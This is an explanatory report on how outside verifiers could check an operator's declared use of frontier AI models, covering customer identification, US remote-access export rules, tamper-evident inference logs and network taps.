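# Verifying declared deployments of frontier AI models: customer records, inference logs, workload classification and hardware attestation

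## Declared deployments and what can be checked about them

Verifying declared AI deployments means checking, from outside, an organisation's statements about which highly capable AI models it runs, for whom, for what purposes and on which chips. The organisation that runs the computers and makes this declaration is the operator, which may be a company or a government. The verifier, which checks the declaration, may be another state, a national agency or an international inspectorate. Much of the interest comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals have done the same. The field is only a few years old, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of its tools.

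Suppose an operator hands over this declaration:

> From 1 January to 30 June, our cluster of 10,000 AI chips serves model M to hospitals, universities, software companies and subscribers to a consumer chat service. It serves no armed force or intelligence agency. It trains no model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on one job together. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes. The operator could exceed this limit, and so make the declaration false, without installing any new machines. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second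 and passes 10²⁵ in about 29 days, roughly a sixth of the declared period.

### From a question to a chip

A nurse in one of the hospitals asks a note-taking application to summarise a patient's history. The company behind the application adds standing instructions to the request and sends both to the developer of model M through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer's software checks that the account is allowed to use M and passes the request to the cluster, which may belong to a cloud company that rents out computers.

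*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the last part of a request's route to the model. The request reaches the data centre encrypted. A gateway inside the facility decrypts it, and it then travels over the internal network to the servers whose chips hold the model, often as readable text, though some operators also encrypt the internal links. The reply takes the same path back.

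Each party has different information. The application company knows the nurse's account and the text, but must rely on the developer's claim that M wrote the summary. The developer knows which model ran and can usually read the request and the reply, but its customer is the application company, so it may never learn that the request came from a nurse, or even from a hospital.

Cloud providers know more about the machines a customer rents than about what the customer runs on them. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. Providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment data and internet addresses. They know what hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, how much power the cluster draws and how much data moves between its machines. Some also record how busy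 each chip's cores and memory are. Providers design their services so that they do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can falsify much of the personal information in these records but can hardly alter the billing record of hardware and hours. That second assurance depends on the cloud company being a separate firm from the customer. Several leading AI companies run their own data centres and could alter the billing records they keep, so a verifier checking their deployments has one fewer independent source of evidence.

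Chips are the easiest part of the chain from user to hardware for an inspector to find and count, but it is hard to tell from them why someone made a request. When a nurse asks a model a question, she knows her reason for asking, but the question is an array of numbers by the time it reaches a chip.

### Five claims in one declaration

The operator's three sentences contain five claims, which can fail separately and which call for different evidence.

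1. The customers are who the operator says they are, so that an account listed as a hospital belongs to a hospital. The evidence is customer identification: checking and recording who buys computing power or model access. Banks have long done this under the name know-your-customer, or KYC.
2. Model M produced the outputs, and no stronger or altered model stood in for it. The evidence is an inference log, a stored record of requests, outputs and the settings under which the model produced them. A verifier can test entries by replay, which means running a logged computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.
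3. The chips did the declared type of work. A job that a set of chips carries out, such as training a model or answering requests, is a workload. Workload classification infers the type from outside signs such as power draw, without a look at code or data. Some of the signs come from telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and memory use.
4. The work served the declared purposes. Here the evidence is the text of requests and replies, read beside what the verifier knows about the customer.
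5. The operator left nothing out. The evidence is compute accounting, which adds up the chip-hours of all declared workloads to see whether any are missing, and network taps, devices on the cables that copy or fingerprint the data passing through.

An operator could pass four of these checks and fail the fifth. For example, every line of a log may be accurate even though the log covers only nine-tenths of the chips.

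An obvious worry about logs is that the operator writes them. The usual remedy is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one letter gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string unless they can guess its contents. An operator can therefore commit to a log by handing over its hash at once and keeping the file. If the verifier later asks for the file, the hash shows whether anyone has changed it since. Both main designs in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rely on such commitments. But an operator can commit to a false record, so a commitment has to come with some check that the record was right when the operator made it.

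Hardware can supply part of that check. Attestation is a report of what software or configuration is running, signed with a key held in the hardware. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. Baker and colleagues explain how two parties that distrust each other would use one. Both read a test program in advance. Each then supplies encrypted data that only this program, on specific hardware, can open, and a signature confirms that the result came from the program they approved. The verifier could learn whether the hospital records obey a rule without its staff reading about any patient. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the trusted execution environments now on sale. The alternative is a trusted cluster, a small, secured set of machines on which both sides agree to examine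 sensitive records.

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why it would not be enough for the verifier to buy a subscription and put questions to M. The verifier would learn nothing about deployments that the public cannot access. A dishonest operator might recognise the test and behave well while it lasted, though Baker and colleagues think recognising it may be difficult. And M's answers would show how it behaves, but not how its developer trained it.

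### Purpose has no physical signature

A satellite photograph can show conclusively both that a missile silo exists and what it is for, because a silo is a large, fixed structure with one use. Some older weapons were even easier to verify. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative inspection, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

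Uranium is a harder case because the same types of centrifuge make fuel for reactors and material for bombs (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). To make bomb material, the owner runs them longer and in a different configuration. But the products still differ, and an inspector with the right instrument can measure how enriched the uranium is.

AI workloads lack even that physical difference. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. With inference, even the data may not distinguish legitimate use from misuse. Harack and colleagues give the example of a request to find weaknesses in software, which is legitimate if the person asking means to repair them and misuse if that person means to break in. The exchange with the model could be word for word the same in both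 cases. The power draw, the chip's signed report and a complete and accurate log would then be the same too. Cankaya and colleagues accordingly consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material or even DNA synthesis equipment.

Harack and colleagues set aside any agreement that is solely about intent, since no observation could confirm it, and look for the observable consequences of intent. Whoever drafts a declaration therefore has to replace the purpose with something observable. The example already does this by listing four classes of customer and excluding two, rather than promising "peaceful use". Harack and colleagues would go further and have the operator file an inference plan in advance. The plan could name the model by a fingerprint, identify the hardware, list permitted topics, cap the computation for each request and set different limits for different categories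 of user. The operator would then record each exchange in an inference transcript, which automated tests could compare with the plan.

This substitution is imperfect because the trace may not match the purpose. For example, a university is a civilian customer, but some university laboratories do military research. A verifier could confirm every customer on the list and still not know whether the declaration achieved what the other state wanted from it. Baker and colleagues treat translating policy aims into checkable rules as a separate, unsolved problem, and going from "civilian purposes" to "these classes of customer" is an example of it.

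### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

- Subgoal 1A: the declared uses happened as declared, so that the models and outputs really came from the process the operator described.
- Subgoal 1B: the uses, once accurately described, comply with the rules.
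- Subgoal 2A: the declared clusters did no large undeclared work.
- Subgoal 2B: no large undeclared clusters exist.

If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies. 1A and 1B have to be separate because an operator can break a rule either by describing its activity falsely or by describing a forbidden activity truthfully and hoping that nobody objects.

In the example, the claims about the model and the type of workload belong to 1A. The claim about purpose belongs to 1B, and the claim that the operator left nothing out belongs to 2A. The declaration does not address subgoal 2B because it covers only one cluster, so the operator could comply with it fully while serving a military customer from another building.

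Customer identity fits the framework least well. Baker and colleagues consider rules about models, data and code. Harack and colleagues allow for rules that vary by user, but they leave the systems that would establish a user's identity out of scope. To check customer identity, a verifier has to use a separate literature, written for cloud companies and modelled on banking.

The division into subgoals also shows where a scheme is weak. Suppose the checks on 1A, 1B and 2B each catch 95 per cent of violations and the check on 2A catches 20 per cent. A calculating operator would cheat at 2A, so the whole scheme would catch about 20 per cent of violations, and better tests elsewhere would not raise that share. Baker and colleagues, who make this argument, add that it ignores differences in how difficult or expensive each kind of cheating is, and the possibility that an operator spreads small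 violations over several subgoals. To guard against this spreading, they suggest a margin, such as designing each check to catch violations half the size of those the agreement as a whole forbids.

False alarms matter too, because an accusation between rival states has serious consequences. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigation to a temporary halt of the cluster.

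Their framework covers large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips at work for several months. This suits the training limit in the example, since a forbidden run would take up the whole cluster for a month. It is poorly suited to the customer list, because a military user with one-thousandth of the traffic would occupy the equivalent of ten chips out of 10,000, which a method designed to detect months of missing work could easily miss. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, might be dangerous without wide deployment. Harack and colleagues go further, saying that even a little use might be enough for help with a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier might have to examine a large proportion of all exchanges closely. Finding a hidden customer would therefore probably require inspecting individual records, which is more intrusive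 than checking the totals that can expose a hidden training run.

### Why show use instead of capability

A state that wants to reassure a rival will find it hard to prove that its AI is incapable of some harm. Harack and colleagues explain that proving the absence of a capability takes a great deal of evidence of various kinds, whereas demonstrating a capability is enough to prove it exists. Declared activity gives the verifier a better starting point because it is a finite list of concrete claims. The supply of known chips is also finite, so each hour of work the operator accounts for leaves less room for hidden work.

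A country that shows how it uses AI chips can also keep its access to them. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly out of concern that they might contribute to weapons or human rights abuses. Shavit suggests that a checkable list of permitted uses might prevent or reverse such restrictions. Baker and colleagues argue that chip companies could sell more if governments could verify what buyers do with the chips instead of barring whole countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a similar exchange under much stricter terms. A member country could keep using its AI chips as long as supervision confirmed that the use was safe, and the supervisors could rerun declared workloads to test the declarations.

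Verifying how models are used, rather than how they are developed, has serious drawbacks. Baker and colleagues judge declaring the use of clusters to be far more sensitive than declaring their ownership, since the supporting records contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues expect rules on deployment to demand more private and security-sensitive information than rules on development, and they favour agreements about how states create models over agreements about what states do with them. An operator that has served only hospitals can also start serving an army overnight with the same model, whereas a state that never trained the model would first have to train it. Verifying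 use therefore looks attractive mainly to a state that wants to keep strong models for commerce and can accept continuous inspection.

### How the question widened from training to use

The early proposals were about training. In March 2023 Shavit described a system in which software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run so that inspectors could confirm where the snapshots came from, and governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build a secret stockpile. He deliberately excluded the use of models after training, because people can copy finished weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Enforcing rules on that hardware would mean surveillance of personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

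A second line of work focused on cloud customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies should identify clients who buy very large amounts of computing power and report the high-risk ones to the government. This proposal too was about model development, and a footnote excludes inference. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on American providers' foreign customers, under an executive order that the government has since revoked.

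In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for cloud companies, which would keep records and verify what customers do. They concluded that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference with data they already held, but could not confirm which model a customer had deployed without seeing the customer's code or data. Their definition of a provider also excluded services that sell access to a ready-made model. In the example, such a scheme would identify the developer of M as a customer of the cloud company but would not include the hospital.

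Surveys of AI verification came to cover deployment gradually. Scher and Thiergart (2024) organised their review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, around three aims: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that model tests are authentic. They called monitoring inference critical to many policy goals but covered it briefly, and warned that it is difficult because the verifier must know about all inference that takes place. In 2025, Baker et al. and Harack et al. both treated deployment as a main subject alongside development. Harack et al. judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that a few years of serious effort could change this.

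Law has moved more slowly than the research. In September 2026, Ansari compared the training thresholds in the European Union's rules, the revoked American order and the emerging British code, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. He also rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the point of use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The customer checks proposed for cloud computing do not carry over directly to inference, because they were designed for a few large, identifiable clients with long-running jobs, while requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, many of them written by other programs.

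## Identifying the customer behind the computing power

When the developer of model M rents its chips, the records that could confirm the operator's customer list are in at least two places. The cloud company's files show who rents chips, and the developer's files show who pays to use the model. A verifier checking that M serves hospitals and no armed force mainly needs the developer's files, but American customer identification rules deal almost entirely with chip rental.

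The building may belong to yet another company. Landlords who only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls had little to do with them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). The landlord's contract is with the owner of the servers and need not mention the people who log in to them.

### From the account form to the ultimate parent

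In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce drafted a procedure for cloud companies, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. It covers "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out raw computing power and storage. When a foreign customer opened an account, the provider would record a name, an address, an email address, a telephone number, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. The provider would then check the customer's identity against documents, such as a passport or a company registration, or by other means, such as a commercial database. The draft defines a customer as the individual or entity that contracts with the provider, so in the example the customer is the developer of M, not the hospital.

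A registered name is of little use if the company exists only to hold the account, so the provider also has to find out who is behind the company. The Department of Commerce draft calls these people beneficial owners and defines them as individuals who either exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. Ownership often runs through several companies, and the usual method is to multiply the ownership shares along the chain. If an investor owns half of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the customer, the investor owns 30 per cent of the customer and counts as a beneficial owner.

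Other tests trace ownership to a company instead of a person. The American export rule of November 2026 depends on where the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. Model developers also set their own tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2025 that it would refuse to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell, such as China.

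These tests can give different results for the same customer. A publicly traded company with thousands of small shareholders may have no beneficial owner at the 25 per cent mark, even though its headquarters are easy to identify. A 30 per cent stake held by a company would be too small to count under Anthropic's test. An operator and a verifier would therefore have to agree on one definition of ownership before comparing lists, or accurate records would produce false alarms.

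A reseller rents capacity from a large provider and rents it out under its own name, so the provider's files show only the reseller. Under the 2024 draft, American providers would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identity programmes. This would have extended the check to the resellers' customers, but the provider would have relied on the reseller's own files, and the reseller earns money from every customer it accepts.

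Files also go out of date as companies merge, move or change hands. Scheduled checks alone would not catch a sale until the next review, so a sound procedure would also reopen a file whenever the ownership, the source of payment or the amount of rented hardware changed. The 2024 draft would have required providers to keep each file for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and to certify their programmes to the Department of Commerce every year.

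Under the draft, the provider would keep the files and have to limit other parties' access to them. The government would receive descriptions of how each programme worked and could follow up. Existing export regulations similarly require exporters to keep their records for five years and produce them when the authorities ask. Both arrangements give access only to the American government. A rival state that wanted to verify an American declaration would need a right of inspection that neither provides.

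### The 2024 proposal and its successors

The 2024 draft does not appear to have become law. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described it that December as a proposal that the Department of Commerce might update within weeks. In January 2025 the government revoked the executive order behind the draft's provisions on AI training. The identity checks rested on an older order, from January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their whole legal basis. The export rule of November 2026 did not finalize the checks either. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, and the draft would have gone into a different part of the federal code.

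In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce office that runs export controls, concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014. According to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this meant that until November 2026 a data centre could rent chips remotely to customers in a country even if shipping the same chips there required a licence.

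On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes the vote partly to a common belief that the Bureau lacked this power. The bill concerns the Bureau's authority, but Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expected compliance to require cloud companies to verify customers and document individual transactions.

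Three days after the vote, customer identification entered export law through a separate rule in the Federal Register (2026), which opened a way for certain advanced chips to go to China. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. One condition is that the recipient of the chips operate "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The law firm Pillsbury lists these procedures and the physical security of the chips among the rule's end-user requirements. The rule thus relies on a buyer in China to screen remote users, although China is the country whose access the United States wants to limit. A licence application can show that the buyer has a procedure, but it is weak evidence that the buyer will turn customers away.

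In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then confirmed that the duty to obtain a licence for advanced chips depends on the company as well as the destination. Shipping them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country requires a licence, just as shipping them to China does. The Bureau also told bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities. It did not settle what should happen when a non-Chinese company owns the chips and rents them to a Chinese one.

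### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, and it has been in force since 19 November 2026. Its main provision is section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

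The rule's text sets out a licence requirement, which is also how lawyers describe it. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The licence covers the movement or changed use of the chips, and renting them out triggers the requirement. V³ Aware's headline, *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, instead suggests a duty to identify users, while AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

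The press accounts are still partly right, because nobody can comply with the new control without finding out who their customers are. According to the Bureau's summary, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out robust due diligence on their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. They therefore identify customers to decide whether a licence is necessary. The rule does not create a register of everyone who uses the machines, and a data centre with no large customer from the listed countries does not have to file a customer list.

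Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains section 744.24 in detail. The section concerns companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than twenty of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, although Johnson places the restricted ones in the embargoed countries too. A data centre in Norway would be covered if it served a Chinese company on a large enough scale.

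"Knowledge" has a broad meaning in export law. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. But an exporter that made reasonable enquiries and received convincing false answers would seem to lack the knowledge that triggers the rule. This limits the rule's usefulness to a verifier, because a seller can comply fully and still have a customer file that is wrong.

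The licence requirement begins where a data centre gives these companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit merely because its chips are in several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sources differ on whose access counts towards the total. The Bureau's introduction describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". The difference matters because ten Chinese firms that each rented 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be under the limit individually but over it together. The law firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

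The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre that served only European customers later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current holder of the chips was not involved in the original purchase. Customer files therefore need regular updating, because the sale of a customer to a new parent company could trigger the licence requirement just as a new contract could.

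Data centres that served such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which in practice threatens their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising because the Bureau had for years regarded remote computing as outside its regulations.

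The rule's licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes without its supplier holding a licence, but the supplier would need one if the retailer used the chips to train a language model. Identity documents cannot distinguish the two cases because the customer is the same company, so the supplier would have to know how the retailer was using the chips.

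The first reported effects are commercial. According to the AIAIAI.FYI summary, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests that at least some providers could tell which of their large contracts the rule covered. The figure does not show how many customers concealed their ownership.

### What the threshold means in chips

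Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication makes chips comparable, since most can handle short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

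The limit is therefore 757 chips, close to the commonly used figure of 760, and the 758th exceeds it. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed. The B200, a later and faster Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 36,000, reaches the limit at 334. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of performance, fewer chips are needed to reach it with each faster generation.

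A cluster of 758 H100s amounts to a small data centre. The chips fill 95 servers of eight chips each, which together draw just under a megawatt at the manufacturer's maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.1 million a month, so a private individual or small laboratory is unlikely to reach the threshold by accident.

In the example declaration, the threshold is useful for checking the training limit but almost useless for checking another claim. If the operator's 10,000 chips are H100s, the whole cluster has about 13 times the threshold amount. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as before, so a tenant with 758 chips, about the threshold amount, would need about 382 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. To break the training limit within the declared six months, a tenant would need more than twice as many chips, well above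 the threshold. A provider following the rule would then have to investigate the tenant's ownership if it had any reason to suspect a connection with a listed country.

At the other extreme, the hidden military user with one-thousandth of the traffic uses ten chips, which amount to 158,320 TPP, or 1.3 per cent of the threshold. It would also pass the rule's test if it belonged to a country outside the listed group, because the test concerns nationality. The test does not distinguish a Chinese hospital from the Chinese army, and it does not cover a European arms company.

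The Bureau of Industry and Security runs a separate programme that approves foreign data centres in advance, using a test closer to the wording of the declaration. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries must have no ties to military end users. Like the declaration, the test concerns what an organisation does, but it applies to the company that runs the data centre, so a verifier would have to extend it to the customers.

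### How customer records fail

The investigation of Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips, shows how much can remain in doubt after the seller has recorded a customer's name. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips on. Johnson calls it a Chinese company and cites reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to sales to China of more than $7 billion, which the outlet connects with a former Megaspeed executive. The suspicions are unproven, and the sums may not measure the same thing. But Stan's and Johnson's reports, published on the same day, disagree about the company's nationality, which under the November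 rule decides whether a licence is necessary.

Correctly identifying the owner would also not show where the chips went afterwards, which requires checks on the location of the hardware. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, some 1,500 times the power of a cluster at the threshold. If the estimate is even roughly right, the sellers' records of who bought those chips, taken together, failed on a very large scale.

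Nobody seems to have measured how often cloud providers' identity checks catch a company with something to hide, but checks at an earlier step, when the company is set up, have been measured. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent enquiries to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. A shell company, which has no business of its own, can hide its owner if the firm that creates it never asks who the owner is. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. The study is old, and many countries have since tightened their laws. But a cloud provider that checks a company's registration relies on the work of such firms, so a genuine certificate of registration may belong to a company whose owner nobody checked.

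Resellers make this weakness worse. If three companies in a chain each correctly identify the real party behind their own customer in 90 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of cases. The November rule covers indirect access, so it applies beyond the first reseller, but each extra company still makes the data centre's information less reliable.

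Sellers of model access have a different problem, because they have far more customers and a new account takes minutes to open. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so every one of those accounts had got past its customer checks. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which an ordinary business user might reach in a few months. Better paperwork when each account was opened might have made the fraud harder, but Anthropic uncovered it by comparing many accounts after they had been active and linking them through shared internet addresses and other traces of use.

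The number includes only the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found. Nobody knows how many went unnoticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. But it does show that a limit on each account is a poor guide to a customer's size. A verifier needs to consider all the accounts that one party controls, and only the developer has the records needed to link them.

An account registered under a customer's real name may also be used by someone else. A university laboratory may open an account honestly and then share it with a partner in military research, or a subscriber may lend a password. The customer's file would still pass every identity check, so only usage records could reveal the other user, though they might not.

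Customer identification works only if there is a customer. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer has no account with the developer or a cloud company, and the only commercial record may be the sale of the hardware. A state agency that runs a model on its own cluster does not need to issue an invoice. In the example, if the operator both developed M and owned the 10,000 chips, it could let a military unit use them without creating a customer file. The declaration would then be false even though the customer list was accurate and complete.

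### What identity records expose

Even a basic customer file reveals a lot about a person. The 2024 draft set no minimum rental size, so a foreign student who rented one small machine for an afternoon would have had to supply the same categories of information as a company that rented thousands. The draft applied to foreigners, but providers would have had to ask everyone to find out who was foreign, so Americans too would have had to give some proof of their status. The log of internet addresses may be the most revealing item because it shows roughly where a customer was each time they used the account, and a leak could endanger a journalist or a political exile.

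Companies and states have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing customer records. A cloud company's customer list is worth money to its competitors. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a list of who uses a country's most capable models, and how heavily, it could work out which laboratories and ministries to watch.

The first remedy is a high threshold. Egan and Heim aimed their 2023 scheme at buyers of very large amounts of computing power partly to protect privacy, and a threshold of 758 H100s excludes almost every private individual. But thresholds protect privacy by leaving small customers unexamined, and the hidden military user in the example is a small customer. A high threshold would therefore prevent a full check of the declaration's claim about armed forces.

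Because the claim concerns institutions, a verifier needs to know only that an account belongs to a hospital, not which nurse used it. The application company could give the developer the name and type of each client organisation without naming staff or patients. This does not work for subscribers to the consumer chat service, because they are individuals.

A second remedy is to leave the files with the provider and let the verifier see only a sample. The operator could commit to its customer list with a hash, as with a log, so that it could not rewrite the list after learning which entries the verifier wanted. The verifier would then draw requests at random from the period and ask for the file of the customer behind each one. If a hidden customer accounts for a share *f* of the requests, the chance that at least one of *n* draws hits it is

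1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A customer with 7.6 per cent of the traffic, about the share that 758 chips would carry in a cluster of 10,000, has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 38 random draws. For a customer with 0.1 per cent of the traffic, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 draws, most of which would involve opening the files of people and companies that had done nothing wrong.

After drawing a false file, the verifier still has to recognise that it is false. If its examination exposes a false identity half the time, no number of draws can raise the chance of catching a single false account above 50 per cent. Past a certain point, a verifier would gain more from examining each file thoroughly, for example by writing to the hospital, than from opening more files. This would also intrude on fewer people's privacy.

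Another drawback of disclosure on request is that it shows the provider which customers the verifier suspects. The verifier could hide a targeted request among random ones, but this would mean opening more innocent customers' files. The two sides could also examine the customer list on a trusted cluster and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether any customer has a parent on a list of defence companies. That would protect honest customers better than any paper procedure, but the answer would be no more accurate than the ownership records used.

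## Recording inference so that the record cannot be changed later

Customer files show who may use model M. To find out what those customers did with it, a verifier needs the inference log, which the operator writes and stores on its own machines.

Suppose an inspector arrives in July and asks for the log of the declared six months. The operator could have reworded or deleted entries beforehand. It might also have kept no log and fabricated one in the last week of June, since language models are good at inventing plausible requests and replies. The dates on the files don't rule this out, because whoever controls a computer can set its clock. Even an honest operator's log gives the inspector little reason to trust it, because it looks the same as a careful forgery.

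### Fingerprints now, contents later

A verifier can detect later changes to the record if it holds evidence from the time of use that the operator cannot alter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a procedure for this. While M is answering requests, the verifier receives signed hashes of the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to load the corresponding data into a trusted cluster, which recomputes the hashes and reports whether they match.

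If the operator edits a record, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds. If the operator deletes a record, the verifier will still have its hash, but the operator will be unable to produce the contents. A record invented later cannot match a hash the verifier already has. As with the customer list, the operator must send the hashes before it learns which records the verifier will choose to check.

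Commitments cover only traffic that has been hashed. If the operator's own software computes the hashes, the verifier has to trust the operator that no traffic was skipped. The hashing therefore has to happen at a point that all traffic must pass through and that the operator does not control alone. A network tap fixed to the cable can do this.

### Where to put a tap

Engineers divide a data centre's traffic into two kinds. North-south traffic runs between the building and the outside world and includes requests, replies and administrators' commands. East-west traffic runs between the machines inside.

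North-south traffic is light. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 chips serving a chat model sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second, most of it overhead rather than text, and that a site of 200,000 chips sends out about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, the tapping equipment would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01 per cent of the cost of a $9.3 billion site.

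Taps on the east-west links would cost more, at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the site's cost for the links to storage and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent for the optical links between chips. A tap on the storage links can record which model's weights the chips loaded and which datasets they read. The traffic between chips is so heavy that Cankaya considers only random samples of it practical. Some of that traffic never reaches an optical cable, because chips in the same rack increasingly communicate over copper, which nobody can tap without electronics in the line or help from the switch manufacturer. For checking a customer list, the north-south links are the obvious place to start, because they carry the requests and replies.

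The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues described in 2026 is a tap of this kind. It sits between the point where the data centre decrypts incoming requests and the internal network that distributes them to the servers. The nurse's request would pass through it as readable text on the way in, and M's summary would pass through on the way out. A large site would probably have many of these devices, perhaps one per group of several thousand chips.

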